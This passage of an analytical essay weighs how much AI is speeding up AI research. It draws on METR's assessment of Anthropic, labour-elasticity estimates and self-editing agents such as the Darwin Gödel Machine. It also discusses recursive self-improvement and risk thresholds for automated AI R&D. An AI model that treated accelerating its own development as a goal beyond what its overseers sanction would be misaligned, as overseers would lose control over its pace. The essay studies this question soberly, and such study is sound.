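Studies outside the AI companies show where some of the gain is lost. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra code was therefore not obviously worse, but a firm can get twice as many code changes without getting twice as much useful software.

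In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Untested hypotheses pile up when they become easier to think of but not to test. AI research may have less of this problem than biology because many of its experiments run entirely on computers, though those experiments must still share a limited supply of computers.

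People's impressions of their own speed are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgment still matters for surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the wording and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

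### METR's measurement of overall progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study published that November, comes closest to measuring the third number. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

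METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on a recent rate roughly twice the earlier one, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

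These estimates allow a rough version of the intervention test. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With the earlier period's AI, the pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.18, or by about 38%, so newer AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The multiple is about 1.2 if the pace rose only to 1.4 and AI accounts for half the increase, and about 2.1 if the pace rose to 2.8 and AI accounts for 80% of it.

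The public has to take the 80% largely on trust because outsiders can't check the most important step. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work.

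Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

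### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the starting point. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from spring 2026, when Anthropic published two estimates. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast counting from Opus 4.6, released only months later, because a single strong model, Mythos Preview, dominated the later period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could still be read as one jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading much harder to defend.

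A commenter called nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but suggests a different cause. Epoch AI had already found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI produced almost all of that acceleration, and Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

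This is the best public alternative to METR's explanation. If it is right, Anthropic's researchers might have been only slightly slower with older AI. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes the larger share to AI only for the current pace. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a new training method should raise the pace once, whereas help from AI should increase as the AI improves.

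The shape of the curve does not yet clearly support either one. As far as nostalgebraist can see from sparse data, Anthropic's scores rose in a roughly straight line before the change and again after it. If each point on the index stands for a fixed percentage improvement, this is a jump from one exponential to a faster one, which is a rise in k rather than evidence that r is above 1.

But AI may have to add more and more labour just to keep progress at twice the old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while hiring continues at about the old rate. The same result appears in semi-endogenous growth theory, where a one-time gain in researchers' productivity raises growth only temporarily.

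### How much extra labour a doubling requires

Cotra also uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Overall capability depends on software and training compute. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and only software progress has sped up, software progress must have more than doubled in speed, perhaps reaching 2.5 to 3 times its earlier rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

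Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because easier discoveries have been running out faster for several months. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have done as much.

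Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which agrees surprisingly well. This is weak confirmation, because people have judged their own speed badly before. Other estimates of how labour affects progress differ widely. The table gives figures from Cotra and from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with the elasticity of progress to research labour that each implies.

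| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles overall progress | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 times | 0.33 |
| Cotra | about 10 times | 0.30 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | about 40 times | 0.19 |

If AI made researchers four times as productive, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast with the highest elasticity and 1.3 times as fast with the lowest. Even a company that measured its researchers' productivity perfectly could therefore be unsure how much faster AI was improving. METR's result suggests that Anthropic's spring estimate understated what extra labour achieves, unless AI has multiplied labour by far more than anyone reports or something else caused most of the acceleration.

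In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who earlier estimated the returns to software research with Eth, divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first step much stronger than he did before. He thinks the speed-up rules out the most severe computing bottlenecks at the second step, because progress roughly doubled when the growth of labour sped up but the growth of computing power did not. A bottleneck could still appear at higher speeds. He raised his estimate of the third step only slightly.

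He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should instead become more optimistic about the third step, since something must explain the faster progress. That seems only partly right. One unusually productive discovery, such as reasoning training, shows that research produced large gains that time, but it is weak evidence of how often such discoveries will occur.

### Programs that improve part of their own machinery

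A single loop is easier to see in a program that edits itself than in company-wide figures, which mix many causes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best. It found a better way to divide up a large calculation used in training Gemini, which made that calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

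This loop is real, because Gemini helped to train its successors more cheaply, but it is weak. If each saving led to another a hundredth as large, the total would hardly exceed the first 1%. The search method stayed fixed, and people still chose the problems and wrote the tests that scored the answers. Google announced only one gain of this kind, so the result can't show whether gains from further rounds would level off.

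*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, including the tools it uses to edit code. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of fixing real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. The final score was lower in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements could not help produce later ones. That comparison is close to the evidence missing from EURISKO, since it checks whether earlier improvements made the program better at finding later ones.

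However, the underlying language model and the procedure for choosing which version to modify next never changed. Both were protected levels in Yudkowsky's sense. There is presumably a limit to how much rewriting the surrounding code can help while the model stays fixed, but 80 rounds are too few to find it. At an AI company the model does change, because each generation helps to build the next, but each cycle takes months of training and involves many people.

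### Between Engelbart and the engineers on their own chips

Engelbart's tools helped with a small part of the work of making better computers, while every gain in chip speed accelerated all of the uploaded chip engineers' thinking. Today's AI falls between these extremes, based on METR's estimates. From October 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace, so year-old AI is about two old-pace years behind. The table applies the same setback to Yudkowsky's two examples. For Intel, it scales down his guess about computers ten years out of date.

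| Who has to use older technology | Slowdown from a setback of two old-pace years |
|---|---|
| Intel's engineers, on Yudkowsky's guess | 1.01 times |
| Anthropic's researchers, on METR's central estimates | 1.6 times |
| Engineers who run on their own chips | 2.5 times |

On these figures, the AI loop is roughly midway between Intel's and the uploaded engineers'. The middle row is by far the least certain of the three calculations, and the lower estimates above would reduce its multiple to about 1.2. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel may also have been too low, as Jed's account of chip design suggested. Even a multiple of 1.2 would be strong compared with railways or data storage, where decades of improvement added a few percent to output.

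The work of deciding what to do is mostly what keeps AI development from being a closed loop. In about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's real tasks, including the two models with the highest scores on its index. None met the standard it sets for employees.

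That human part is shrinking. In an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI takes over more of these choices, something else will limit progress, perhaps computing power for experiments.

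More code per engineer or a higher share of AI-led work would by itself be poor evidence that the loop was strengthening. A second rise in the pace of progress would be much better evidence, especially if computing power grew no faster and nobody had introduced a new training method. By Cotra's naive extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, so such a rise should appear soon if she is right. Developers could also run the intervention test by randomly assigning some teams last year's models for a few months, then comparing how much those teams and the others improve the next system. Repeating the trial each year would show whether the disadvantage of using year-old AI was growing.
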